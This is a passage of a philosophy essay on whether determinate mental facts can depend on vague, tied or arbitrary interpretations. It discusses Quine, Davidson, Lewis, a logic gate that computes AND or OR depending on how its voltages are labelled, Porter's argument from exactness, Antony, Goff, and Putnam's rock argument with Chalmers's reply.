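# Indeterminate interpretation and determinate minds: can a precise mental fact depend on a vague or arbitrary one?

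## Interpretation, implementation and the kinds of indeterminacy

Several theories in the philosophy of mind make facts about a mind depend on a correct interpretation of the system that has it. An interpretation here is a mapping that assigns meanings, beliefs and desires, or the states of a computation, to the physical states of a body, a brain or a machine. Interpretivism holds that having a mental state consists in there being a correct interpretation that ascribes it. Functionalism holds that causal or computational roles fix mental states, and its computational version also needs a mapping to relate an abstract computation to a physical brain.

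There is often more than one correct interpretation, and the standards of correctness are often vague. Yet many facts about minds seem definite. Someone with a toothache is in pain. Someone adding up a restaurant bill is thinking about numbers, and it is hard to believe that nothing settles whether she is. The kind of indeterminacy and the kind of dependence both affect whether such definite facts can depend on indeterminate interpretations.

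### Interpreting from scratch

The modern discussion begins with W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), which imagines a linguist among speakers of a wholly unknown language. Her only evidence is what they say and what happens around them. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking him "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when he assents and when he dissents. If the guess passes every test, the two sentences have what Quine called the same stimulus meaning, which is to say that any stimulation that prompts assent to one prompts assent to the other, and likewise for dissent.

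That still leaves open what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, or it might name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, so the speaker's assents fit every one of these readings and pointing can't distinguish between them. Pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question either, because the linguist also has to translate "is the same as". If she translates it as "is part of the same rabbit as", a "yes" fits the rabbit-part reading.

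Philosophers still argue over whether this trick always works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, philosophers such as Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the question about sameness so that it would settle the matter, while others, such as Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard, think that some odd but workable retranslation is always possible.

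Readings of "gavagai" that differ this way at least make the same whole sentences true. In Quine's second argument, even that agreement fails. Two translators accept the same total theory of nature, A. A rival theory, B, matches A on every sentence about observable events but differs in its theoretical claims. One translator attributes A to the native speaker and the other attributes B, and nothing in his assents and dissents favours either attribution. So they disagree about what he believes. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence in any science fits more than one theory, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that the two translators already agree on everything they could learn from physics, and their translations still differ. A claim is indeterminate in this sense when no fact settles whether it is true, however much anyone knows.

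The strength of Quine's reply depends on which facts he counts as relevant to translation. He counts only physical facts about a speaker's dispositions to observable behaviour. A philosopher who also counts facts about the speaker's brain, or about what caused him to use a word, has more facts with which to choose between readings.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, allowed slightly more evidence than Quine had and renamed the project radical interpretation. His interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. For example, she knows that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But what he holds true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, so she can't infer either from this evidence alone. Davidson therefore adds a principle of charity, under which she assumes that the speaker is rational and believes roughly what a sensible person in his position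 would believe. She can then conclude that he believes it is raining when it rains near him, and that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Even with this principle, different interpretations can fit the evidence equally well. "Rome" might refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" apply to cities in Italy, or "Rome" might refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome and the predicate apply to areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true either way. Davidson thought this was harmless, like having both Fahrenheit and centigrade.

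David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, put the problem in the form that matters most for the metaphysics. Take a man called Karl, and take the whole physical truth about him, down to the charges of his particles and the causal relations among them. What does he believe, desire and mean? Lewis was not asking how anyone could find out. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?" His answer was a set of constraints drawn from common sense about persons:

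- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and his training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give good reasons for his bodily movements, ideally so that whatever he does has the highest expected utility of the options open to him.
- Truthfulness: he and his conversational partners try to say "a lion is here" only when a lion is there, and expect this of each other.
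- Generativity: finitely many rules, preferably simple ones, yield the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his attitudes stay the same whether one expresses them in his language or in the interpreter's.

The correct account of Karl is the one that conforms to these constraints "for the most part, more or less". The hedge matters because the constraints can conflict, and an account can satisfy the whole set well or badly. For example, a reading that makes Karl wiser may need messier rules for his grammar. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later called his statement of the problem too individualistic, because it treated Karl as if he were the only one of his kind. He accepted that small indeterminacies would remain, including the one about rabbit stages, but doubted that large ones would. He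 eventually added a preference for interpretations on which words and thoughts are about natural properties.

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, uses the term "interpretivism" more narrowly, for a view he finds in Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, the following is knowable a priori: someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. Lewis isn't an interpretivist in this sense, since the all-knowing figure in his paper only dramatizes a question about what determines what. He is one in the broader sense, because he thinks having a belief consists in its being part of a system of attitudes that fits the constraints well enough.

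### Implementing a computation

Functionalism also raises questions of interpretation. A functionalist might define pain as whatever state bodily damage typically causes and which in turn causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is then in pain, whatever the state is made of. Computational functionalism specifies the role as a place in a computation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces the idea to Hilary Putnam, who noticed that very different hardware can run the same Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules) and that very different creatures can apparently share a psychological state. He thought the best explanation was that the program specifies the state.

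A Turing machine, though, is a mathematical object with no location or causal powers, so a physical system has to implement it for anything to happen. In *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Schweizer (2012) lists electronic circuits, Victorian gears and a person with pencil and paper among the systems that could. A physical system implements a computation under an interpretation, which pairs each relevant physical state with a computational state. The interpretation succeeds when the physical changes match the steps of the program. Schweizer points out that one program can run on many devices and that one device can count as running many programs.

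A gate with two input wires and one output wire illustrates this. Each wire carries either a low or a high voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. This fully describes the gate's physical behavior. We can interpret high as 1 and low as 0.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low = 0 | low = 0 | low = 0 |
| low = 0 | high = 1 | low = 0 |
| high = 1 | low = 0 | low = 0 |
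| high = 1 | high = 1 | high = 1 |

The output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. We can keep the same gate, voltages and row order but let high mean 0 and low mean 1.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low = 1 | low = 1 | low = 1 |
| low = 1 | high = 0 | low = 1 |
| high = 0 | low = 1 | low = 1 |
| high = 0 | high = 0 | high = 0 |

Now the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, and the gate computes OR.

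Stated generally, let *g* be the physical function that takes two input voltages to an output voltage, and let *f* be the labelling of voltages with digits. The gate computes a logical function *F* under *f* when

*f*(*g*(*a*, *b*)) = *F*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

for all four pairs of input voltages *a* and *b*. One labelling satisfies the equation with *F* as AND, the other with *F* as OR. Building the gate into a larger circuit does not break the tie so long as one flips every label in the circuit together. Each AND in the old description becomes an OR, each OR becomes an AND, and each inverter (a component that turns high into low and low into high) remains an inverter.

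Labelling the inputs one way and the output the other gives two more functions, NAND and NOR, the negations of AND and OR. But no labelling of this sort gives exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is true. Its output column has two 1s and two 0s, while the gate's output is low in three rows and high in one. The voltages therefore limit which functions the gate could count as computing, but they don't determine whether it computes AND or OR. Putnam later argued for the much stronger claim that every open physical system implements every finite automaton, but the gate example doesn't depend on this.

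Quine's linguist faces a similar problem but can solve it. By Quine's test, a native construction translates as "and" if speakers assent to the compound exactly when they assent to each part. It translates as "or" if they dissent from the compound exactly when they dissent from each part. A linguist who confused "yes" with "no" would therefore translate every "and" as "or". Quine did not count this as indeterminacy, because he thought that once the linguist has identified assent and dissent, she can translate the logical words directly. This solution isn't available for the gate, because neither of its voltages amounts to assent.

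Bishop and Nasuto hold that the physical facts alone never fix a computational description, because someone has to choose how to divide a system into states, where to draw its boundary and how to map its states to symbols. The gate example supports their point about mapping. Many computationalists think a brain, with its many connections to a body and a world, leaves less to choice than a gate on a bench, and the example doesn't settle whether they are right.

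### Four ways of being unsettled

Vague, graded, indeterminate and arbitrary interpretations are different things, though writers on this subject barely distinguish them. An argument that works for one kind can fail for another.

Something is vague when it has borderline cases with no sharp line around them. Suppose a woman slowly loses faith in her brother's honesty over a year. In January she believes he is honest and in December she doesn't, but there is no last day on which she believes it. The days form a sorites series, a chain of cases that runs from a clear yes to a clear no, with each case barely different from the one before. For the gate, the vague question is how high a voltage has to be to count as high.

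A mental state can come in degrees without being vague. Lewis takes Karl's beliefs to come in degrees, and believing to degree 0.7 that it will rain is a precise state. The woman's confidence in her brother might have had an exact value on every day of that year. Vagueness arises when we apply a yes-or-no word such as "believes" to this scale without saying where it starts to apply. Interpretations can also be better or worse by degrees. One account of Karl may make sense of more of his behaviour than another, and may be better by a definite amount.

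In a tie, two or more exact candidates are equally good. Davidson's example is a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take her to mean green, so that her belief about emeralds is true, or to mean blue, so that it is false. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between the two. There need not be a borderline or a gradual slide between them, and AND and OR are related in the same way. Some philosophers treat ties as a form of vagueness. Brian Weatherson, in *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, argues for equating vagueness and indeterminacy, against the intuition that they differ. He discusses an invented word, "child\*", which applies to everyone under sixteen, doesn't apply to anyone eighteen or over, and is undecided for the ages between. To most people, "child\*" seems indeterminate for a seventeen-year-old but not vague, because the undecided zone has sharp edges.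 Whatever the right theory of vagueness is, a tie between two candidates differs in structure from a sorites series, because it lacks the small steps that such a series needs.

Arbitrariness is a property of choices. A choice is arbitrary when the options are equally good and no reason favours the one chosen. Lewis sets the zero and the unit of Karl's desires arbitrarily, and he may do so because Karl's preferences are the same on every scale he could pick. Suppose Karl's desire for tea is 0, for coffee 1 and for wine 3. If we multiply every figure by ten and add five, the values become 5, 15 and 35. An even chance of tea or wine is worth 1.5 on the first scale, which beats coffee at 1, and 20 on the second, which beats coffee at 15. Every other comparison also comes out the same, so Karl's choices could never favour one scale over the other. Whether his desire for tea is zero has a definite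 answer once somebody has picked a scale, but the answer depends on which scale they picked. By contrast, the step from coffee to wine is twice the step from tea to coffee on both scales, so that ratio doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

Arbitrary choices can follow from ties or from vagueness, which is one reason people confuse the three. A tie holds between interpretations whether or not anyone chooses between them. A legislature that sets the voting age at eighteen chooses a sharp line in a vague region, but the resulting rule is precise. A single case can also involve several of these conditions, as with Schweizer's pocket calculator, which accepts numbers of up to six digits. The procedure for addition covers every number, but this device cannot even add a million to a million. Devices can carry out more or less of the procedure, and Schweizer sees no principled cut-off for how much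 is enough to implement addition. He concludes that people draw the line to suit their purposes.

### Supervenience and grounding

"Depends on" covers at least two relations. One is supervenience. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Lewis assumes that Karl's mind supervenes on the physical facts, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe. He states the assumption in a way that allows for indeterminacy. If two ways of completing the account of Karl are equally correct, they are also equally correct for his physical double, and the two Karls still do not differ. Byrne makes the same point about ideal interpreters. An interpreter of two physical duplicates in identical surroundings should judge it indeterminate whether each has the belief, rather than credit one with it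 and deny it to the other.

A fact can supervene on something that does not explain it. The fact that two and two make four supervenes on the voltages in the gate simply because it never varies, but nobody would say that arithmetic holds because of the gate. Grounding is the stronger, one-way relation that the word "because" expresses. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as a party takes place in virtue of people eating, drinking and talking together.

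The distinction matters for what an interpretivist claims. Byrne's formula links belief and interpretation by "if and only if", and he points out that such a link gives no reason to treat either as more basic. It is compatible with the interpreter attributing the belief because the subject has it, which is how we ordinarily think of someone who is good at reading people. That a person believes something in virtue of being correctly interpretable that way is a stronger claim, and Byrne himself declines to read his interpretivism as an account of what constitutes facts about belief. On the stronger claim, interpretation is supposed to take us from the physical facts to the mental facts. The physical facts may be completely definite, like the voltages in the gate, and the mental facts may seem definite too, but the interpretation that connects them is indeterminate.

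### Determinate in a case, and precise

Supervaluation is a well-known rule for reasoning with vague words. It uses all the acceptable ways of making a vague word exact, which philosophers call its precisifications. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of them, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Weatherson supposes, for the sake of argument, that an adult Australian woman is determinately not tall if she is under 170 centimetres and determinately tall if she is over 180, so the acceptable cut-offs lie between those heights. A woman of 185 centimetres is tall on every cut-off, while a woman of 175 is tall on some and not on others. Yet "she is tall or she is not tall" is true of the shorter woman on every cut-off, so the whole sentence is determinately true although neither half is determinately true.

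One can extend the rule from vague words to ties by treating the rival interpretations as the precisifications. "The gate computes AND" is then indeterminate, because it is true on one labelling and false on the other, while "the gate computes AND or it computes OR" is determinately true. The rule has critics, including Weatherson, who once held the supervaluational theory of vagueness and now thinks it false. Philosophers also have several competing accounts of borderline cases, but most of these accounts agree that vague words can have clear cases, which is what matters here.

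A claim is determinate in a case when the facts settle it for that particular system, whatever may be so for others. A property is precise when it has no borderline cases in any possible system. Tallness is determinate in the case of the woman of 185 centimetres, and it is nowhere near precise. Evenness, as a property of whole numbers, is precise, and so it is determinate in every case. The inference runs from precise to determinate and not back again. (Being a child\* is not precise either, even if it isn't vague, because seventeen-year-olds remain undecided.)

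The same goes for minds. Take phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. A man with a raging toothache has excellent grounds for thinking it determinate that he is conscious. But his toothache gives him no grounds for thinking that consciousness is precise, with a definite yes or no for every snail, every foetus at every hour of its development and every damaged brain. His evidence concerns only one system, which is far from any borderline. It is compatible with consciousness being vague in the way tallness is, where a man of 185 centimetres is clearly tall but some shorter men are borderline cases.

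## The argument that determinate minds cannot rest on vague interpretation

Clear cases such as the toothache and the restaurant bill are a problem for anyone who thinks both that minds depend on interpretation and that interpretation is unsettled. The problem comes from four claims that can't all be true, though each has able defenders.

1. Some facts about minds are determinate.
2. Those facts depend on which interpretation of the system is correct.
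3. Which interpretation is correct is indeterminate, because correctness is vague, a matter of degree or arbitrary.
4. A determinate fact cannot depend on an indeterminate one (the determinacy principle).

Let *M* be the fact that the woman with the bill is thinking about numbers, and let *C* be the fact that the correct interpretation of her ascribes thoughts about numbers. *M* is determinate by the first claim and depends on *C* by the second, so the determinacy principle implies that *C* is determinate. But if the unsettledness of interpretation extends to *C*, then *C* is indeterminate, which is a contradiction.

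The "if" matters because the third claim is about which interpretation is correct, and that isn't quite the same as *C*. Suppose two interpretations of the woman tie. On both she is thinking about numbers, but they differ over whether she trusts the waiter. Nothing settles which interpretation is correct, but because both ascribe thoughts about numbers, *C* is determinate by the rule of supervaluation. The contradiction requires good interpretations that differ over the fact in question, as the two labellings of the gate differ over whether it computes AND. One could instead let *C* be the fact that a particular one of the two interpretations is correct. That fact is indeterminate in a tie, but it is doubtful that *M* depends on it, since she is thinking about numbers on the other interpretation as well.

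Degrees don't produce a contradiction by themselves either. If one interpretation fits the woman to degree 0.93 and its nearest rival fits to degree 0.91, the first determinately fits better. Indeterminacy arises when someone has to say how good a fit has to be, or how much untidiness in her grammar is worth accepting for a gain in her rationality.

Arbitrariness raises a slightly different worry. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines a computer that simulates the brain of a woman called Simone, atom by atom. The simulated Simone answers yes when asked whether she is conscious. A person with enough time, pencils and paper could do the same calculation by hand, and the Simone on paper would answer yes too. The post's author doesn't believe that the Simone on paper is conscious. He argues that the digits are related to consciousness only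 because outsiders choose to read them that way, and that on another reading they might be a weather forecast for a city that doesn't exist. If he is right, Simone's mind has a definite character once somebody has picked a reading, but that character depends on the reader, which is absurd for a mind. One commenter replied that electrical impulses passing between blobs of protein don't mean anything outside human minds either, so the argument would count equally against brains. The author later added a note that he had probably made a mistake, and that this was essentially an argument from incredulity.

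### What each answer gives up

Anyone who accepts that the four claims conflict has to reject one of them, or else find a hidden assumption and reject that.

| Answer | What its defenders reject |
|---|---|
| One interpretation is best | That correctness is indeterminate |
| Every good interpretation has its own mind | The assumption that only one interpretation is correct |
| Determinate facts can rest on vague ones | The determinacy principle |
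| Facts about minds are less definite than they seem | That facts about minds are determinate, or at least that they are precise |
| Minds don't depend on interpretation | That facts about minds depend on which interpretation is correct |

Unlike the other answers, the many-minds answer rejects the assumption that at most one interpretation is correct. Suppose two interpretations of a brain are equally good, but one ascribes the thought that it is raining and the other ascribes a different thought. If both are correct, there are two minds, and each determinately thinks what its own interpretation ascribes to it. Defenders of this answer can therefore keep determinate minds, their dependence on interpretation and the determinacy principle. They have more trouble with vagueness than with equally good interpretations, because if it is vague which interpretations are good enough, it seems to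 be vague how many minds there are.

### Porter's argument from exactness

Mitchell Porter (2012), in *Does functionalism imply dualism?*, argues that functionalists who take experience seriously are dualists without noticing it. He argues from colour and from meaning. The argument from meaning concerns a machine that alternates forever between two states. This description fits the Earth, which is alternately near the sun and far from it, and also Porter's habit of joining in on LessWrong, quitting and coming back. Labelling one of the states "close to the sun" doesn't make it about the sun. Porter says that thoughts are about things without any such convention, so being a thought can't consist in being a state of such a machine.

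He makes his argument from vagueness in comments on the site, starting in 2010 with a discussion of the Simone post. Another commenter had pointed out that nothing in a developing brain looks like a switch. Neural organisation builds up gradually in each brain, and it seems to have done so over the history of animals. If consciousness is a matter of functional organisation, the commenter said, then sometimes there is no fact about whether something is conscious.

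Porter agrees that functional organisation is vague but draws the opposite conclusion. He holds that things can't be vague, although words and rough judgements can. A physicist may say that an unmeasured electron has one position, many positions in many worlds, or none, but it makes no sense to say that it has a position and yet no particular position. Porter thinks the same is true of experience. Someone who sees red has an experience with some exact character, even if she couldn't describe it and hasn't noticed all of it. Because a functional state has borderline cases, he concludes that the experience cannot be the functional state.

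Porter describes how a functionalist might try to remove the borderline cases by making the theory more exact. Suppose the difference between seeing two shades of red is whether 4,000 or 4,001 colour neurons are firing. The functionalist then has to say which cells are colour neurons, perhaps those with at least ten receptors of the right kind. She also has to say what counts as firing, which might include a signal that travels the whole length of the neuron's output fibre but not one that dies out near the start. She can go on like this until the theory covers every physical detail, but at each step she could have drawn the line slightly elsewhere, and nothing in the brain gives her a reason to prefer the place she chose.

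Engineers can ignore this problem. If a transistor nearly always holds either no electrons or a thousand, and reliably behaves as a 0 in the first case and a 1 in the second, nobody needs to know which state it is in when it holds 569. Porter accepts this for computers, because we ascribe states to a transistor based on how it behaves. But he says a person's experience exists whether or not anyone ascribes it, and he infers that it must correspond to some physical property that is exact down to the smallest scale. His candidates include quantum entanglement and knots, since a closed loop either has a knot in it or doesn't. When someone objected that a knotted string taken apart atom by atom would at some stage be only half a knot, he answered that he meant knots in something more basic than string, such as the lines of a field. These candidates are guesses, and the argument from vagueness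 gives no reason to prefer one to another.

### Objections and replies

Several commenters thought Porter had only retold the sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Nobody concludes from that puzzle that heaps exist in addition to their grains. Porter replied that "chair" and "bald" are convenient labels that minds put on clusters of atoms, so a borderline chair shows only that the label is vague. He thinks it would be circular to explain minds as labels that minds apply. One critic saw no harm in the circle, and added that perception itself is vague, since a colour between red and orange can partly activate the brain's response to each. The circularity reply is effective against someone who agrees that all vagueness comes from how minds classify things, but not against a philosopher who thinks that some things are vague in themselves.

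The disagreement over gradual change went on longer. Porter offered waking up as a real and fairly sudden change, which must happen to each of us for a first time. He suggested that the decisive event in an embryo could be the first synapse to join two neural systems, since some computations are possible only after it. His opponent replied that people who come round after losing consciousness tend to remember it as gradual, and that even a lamp brightens gradually on a short enough timescale. A grey area might also last far longer than a moment of waking, perhaps for the whole life of an animal that is not quite conscious. In the comments on the 2012 post, a reader raised the evolutionary version of the question, asking whether some ancestor without experience gave birth to a child with it. Porter answered that we could only ever find ourselves in a history that had produced conscious beings.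 The reader pointed out that this doesn't describe any such history.

A more careful critic granted Porter that every possible physical state either has experience or lacks it, but asked why having experience couldn't still come in degrees, as one line can be barely longer or much longer than another. Porter wondered whether "barely having experience" meant anything, since someone whose experiences are all faint still fully has them. Elsewhere he allowed that mental as well as physical states might form a continuum, as long as an exact rule matched the two. So he can accept degrees of experience, but not a brain state for which there is no answer about whether it has experience.

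Porter thought no computational property could meet this standard, and he illustrated why with a computer made of orbiting bodies in a Newtonian world. To read a bit, the machine sends a small probe towards a massive body. If something occupies a certain orbit, the probe swings round and comes straight back, which counts as 1. If the orbit is empty, the probe continues on, which counts as 0. A turn of 180 degrees is a clear 1, and a turn of 179.999999 degrees would surely count as 1 too, but a turn of 90 degrees wouldn't. Somewhere in between, the machine stops registering a 1. Where it stops depends on how the next part of the machine is arranged to catch the probe, and that arrangement can also vary continuously, so any exact cutoff angle would be a stipulation.

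Earlier in the exchange, in answer to Porter's remark about transistors, the critic had argued that nobody has to classify every possible state of a machine in order to call it a computer. Let Σ be the set of all its possible physical states, and let Σ′ be a smaller set within it. The machine runs a program when three conditions hold:

- Under normal operation, states in Σ′ lead only to other states in Σ′.
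- A mapping *f* assigns a computational state to each state in Σ′.
- Whenever the physical laws take a state σ in Σ′ to a state σ′, the program takes *f*(σ) to *f*(σ′).

The critic pictured Σ′ as a group of islands separated by broad channels. The states in the channels have no computational description, but a working machine never enters them, so it is never in a vague computational state. If brains work like this, ordinary brains aren't in vague states either. A burst of cosmic rays might knock someone's brain into a channel, where most states would be those of inert mush. If such accidents were common, he said, we should stop describing the brain as a computer.

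This reply doesn't satisfy Porter, who wants a theory of experience to give an answer for every physically possible state, including states that no brain ever enters. The functionalist can say that ordinary people have determinate minds and leave the channels unclassified. Porter needs a further reason to think there is an answer in the channels too, and the clarity of ordinary experience can't provide one.

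### Antony's conditional

Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues more cautiously that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, with no possible borderline cases, and is correct in that respect, then the common versions of several familiar theories are false. These include functionalism and the identity theory, on which conscious states are physical states of the brain.

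The condition has two parts because a concept can be sharp and mistaken. Someone might have a concept of species on which every animal that ever lived definitely belongs to one species or another, even though evolution produced animals halfway between two species. Similarly, we might be unable to conceive of borderline consciousness because of how we think, even if some snails are borderline conscious. Antony also gives reasons for taking the sharpness of our concept of consciousness seriously, and he argues for it at length in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008).

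A functionalist can accept the whole conditional and infer from functionalism that the concept is either vague or sharp and wrong. So the conditional doesn't refute her position, but it does commit her to one of these conclusions. Antony only asks what would follow if experience were exact, while Porter tries to go further by asserting that it is.

The conditional also covers dualist theories that correlate experience with complex physical or functional properties. A complex property, such as having a brain with a certain organisation, depends on many parts, and a system can usually gain or lose it bit by bit. A dualist who says that experience arises whenever a brain has the right organisation therefore has the same trouble with borderline organisation as a functionalist. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to argue from vagueness to dualism, and it explains why Porter asks for an exact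 physical property instead of adding something non-physical to the vague ones. In the comments on his 2012 post, he says that he sees no need for dualism and wants a new account of what physical things are.

### Identity, laws and grounding

Antony speaks of "identification, realization, or correlation", and the argument changes with the relation. It is strongest for identity. If pain simply is a certain functional state, then whatever is true of the one is true of the other. Philosophers call this rule Leibniz's law. Let *P* be the property of being in pain and *F* the functional property. The argument then runs:

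- If *P* = *F*, then *P* has borderline cases if and only if *F* has them.
- *F* has possible borderline cases and *P* has none.
- Therefore *P* ≠ *F*.

The determinacy principle isn't among the premises. An identity theorist says that there is only one property, rather than one fact that rests on another, and one property can't both have and lack borderline cases.

Leibniz's law applies to features of things, not features of their names. "Mark Twain" has nine letters and "Samuel Clemens" has thirteen, but both name the same man. If vagueness is likewise a feature of words, then "*F*" may be a loose description that fits many exact properties about equally well, and pain may be one of them. This is a problem for Porter in particular, because he holds that only words and judgements are vague, and Leibniz's law alone can't take him from there to his conclusion. He has to return to the colour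 neurons and argue that it would be arbitrary for pain, or the experience of a shade, to be one of these exact properties rather than a neighbouring one. An identity theorist can reply that it is one of them and that nobody will ever find out which, which is hard to believe but not contradictory.

One commenter complained that Porter moves too easily from an experience of something green to something that is itself green. One could make the same complaint about exactness. Even if someone is looking at an exact shade, and it looks exact to her, it doesn't follow that there are exact physical conditions for her having the experience.

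Some dualists hold that experience is a further property of certain physical things, distinct from their physical properties and connected to the brain by laws of nature. Leibniz's law cannot be used to refute this view, because the view already treats the properties as different. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, instead argues that a dualist who also believes all vagueness is a matter of language must hold that it can never be vague whether a thing is conscious. If some large objects are conscious and others aren't, as common sense suggests, then the laws that produce consciousness must be so precise that a slight change to a single particle could decide whether an object has any experience at all.

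Goff finds this deeply implausible, though a dualist could accept it without contradiction. Each brain is in some exact physical state, and a law could pair every such state with a definite answer. But the law would have to pick out one arrangement of billions of particles and exclude another that differs only by a slight shift in one electron, and the known basic laws of physics don't single out arrangements like that. The law's exactness alone isn't the difficulty, since physics already has exact numbers that nobody can explain, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. As the title of his paper suggests, Goff thinks the combination of views leads to panpsychism, on which consciousness is present throughout nature. Michael Tye reaches the same view in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, because he thinks borderline consciousness makes no sense and can find no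 sharp line where consciousness begins.

Most interpretivists need the relation of grounding, and realization is close to it. A brain state realizes an experience when it plays the role that makes for that experience, and it can do so without being identical to it. Both relations hold between two distinct facts, and a fact can differ in many ways from its grounds. For example, a party can last six hours although no guest stays longer than two. So a philosopher who wants to apply the argument to grounding must show that determinacy, unlike duration, can be present in a fact only if it is present in the fact's grounds.

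If her thinking about numbers is supposed to depend on a certain fact about interpretation, and nothing settles whether that fact obtains, it is hard to see how it could explain anything definite. But a fact may have several possible grounds, each sufficient for it, and it may be indeterminate only which of them actually grounds it. Porter and his critic argued over a case like this. Nothing seems to settle exactly which atoms make up a person. Porter thought that this couldn't be true of anything that really exists, and that no exact law could lead from one physical state, through many candidate boundaries, to one definite experience. His critic asked why not, if the experience is the same wherever one draws the boundary. He said that counting the table in front of him as part of the system would make no difference to what the system experiences.

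The argument is weakest if it relies only on supervenience. Arithmetic supervenes on which function the gate computes, as it does on everything else, and arithmetic is determinate even though nothing settles whether the gate computes AND or OR. The determinacy principle would therefore fail if minds only supervened on correct interpretations.

### Determinate in a case, or precise

The first of the four claims can also be read in two ways. It may mean only that some facts are determinate in a particular case, such as the fact that this man with a toothache is in pain, or it may mean that properties like being in pain are precise. Which reading the argument needs depends on where the indeterminacy comes from. The table assumes that the mental facts depend on interpretation and that the determinacy principle holds.

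| Source of indeterminacy | Fact determinate in this case | Property precise |
|---|---|---|
| Vague edges | No conflict if this system is a clear case | Conflict |
| A tie over this very fact | Conflict | Conflict |

If correctness of interpretation is vague only at the edges, a man with a severe toothache can be a clear case both of pain and of the functional role associated with it. Leibniz's law raises no problem either, because both properties are determinate in his case. The conflict arises only for a claim about all possible systems, which is why Antony needs a concept that is sharp in every case and why Porter insists on an answer in the channels.

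Unlike vagueness, a tie between interpretations can affect a clear case. Every voltage in the gate may be far from the borderline between high and low, yet nothing in the gate determines whether it computes AND or OR. If someone's thoughts were tied in this way, her case would be enough to produce the conflict, whatever was true of snails and embryos. James Ross makes an argument of this kind about formal thought. He holds that a person who adds is determinately adding, but that no physical process determinately adds. Ties pose less of a problem for the bare fact that someone is conscious, because a waking adult may count as conscious under every rival interpretation.

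Porter's example of the two shades of red lies between these. A waking adult may be nowhere near the borderline of consciousness, but if she watches a screen change slowly from one red to another, her brain may well pass through states close to the line between two neighbouring shades. Ordinary brains could then be borderline cases quite often, and the picture of islands and broad channels fits them less well. Porter could raise his objection here without needing an answer for every possible system. He would still need the premise that her experience has one exact character at each moment, even when she can't tell which of two shades she is seeing, and her own reports are poor evidence for that.

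## Accepting a unique best interpretation

The most direct way to resolve the conflict is to deny that it is indeterminate which interpretation is correct. A brain may have many possible interpretations, but if one fits better than all the others, a definite mind can depend on that one. Defenders of this answer have to show that physical systems don't allow just any interpretation, and that one of those they do allow is better than the rest. Putnam came to think that physical systems allow practically any interpretation.

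### Putnam's rock

Putnam published his argument in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. The argument concerns finite automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) reconstructs it using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and an ordinary object, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07.

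1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly.
2. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. No total state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever its total state belongs to *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it belongs to *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
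4. Interpret *a* as A and *b* as B.

The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input, and for any other object that never repeats a total state. So if running a certain automaton were enough to have a mind, every rock would have that mind.

Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states. If having a mind is an objective matter, we would need such a line to dismiss *a* as a jumble of unrelated states rather than a real state of the rock, so he doesn't rely on that reply.

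### Reliable transitions and counterfactuals

Chalmers objects instead that the rock goes from *a* to *b* only by luck. In a genuine implementation, the physical state interpreted as A has to lead to the one interpreted as B, however the system came to be in the first state. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a total state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam did argue that *a* causes *b*, on the grounds that someone who knew the laws of nature and the conditions around the rock could calculate that *b* would follow. But she would also need to know the conditions during the following minute, and Chalmers thinks that giving her this information is little better than telling her the answer.

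An automaton can also have states that it doesn't enter on a given run. Under its rules, C might lead to D, even though a run that starts in A never reaches C. Chalmers requires that if the physical system were in the state interpreted as C, it would go into the state interpreted as D. Putnam's recipe matches only one run of the automaton, so it doesn't interpret any state of the rock as C.

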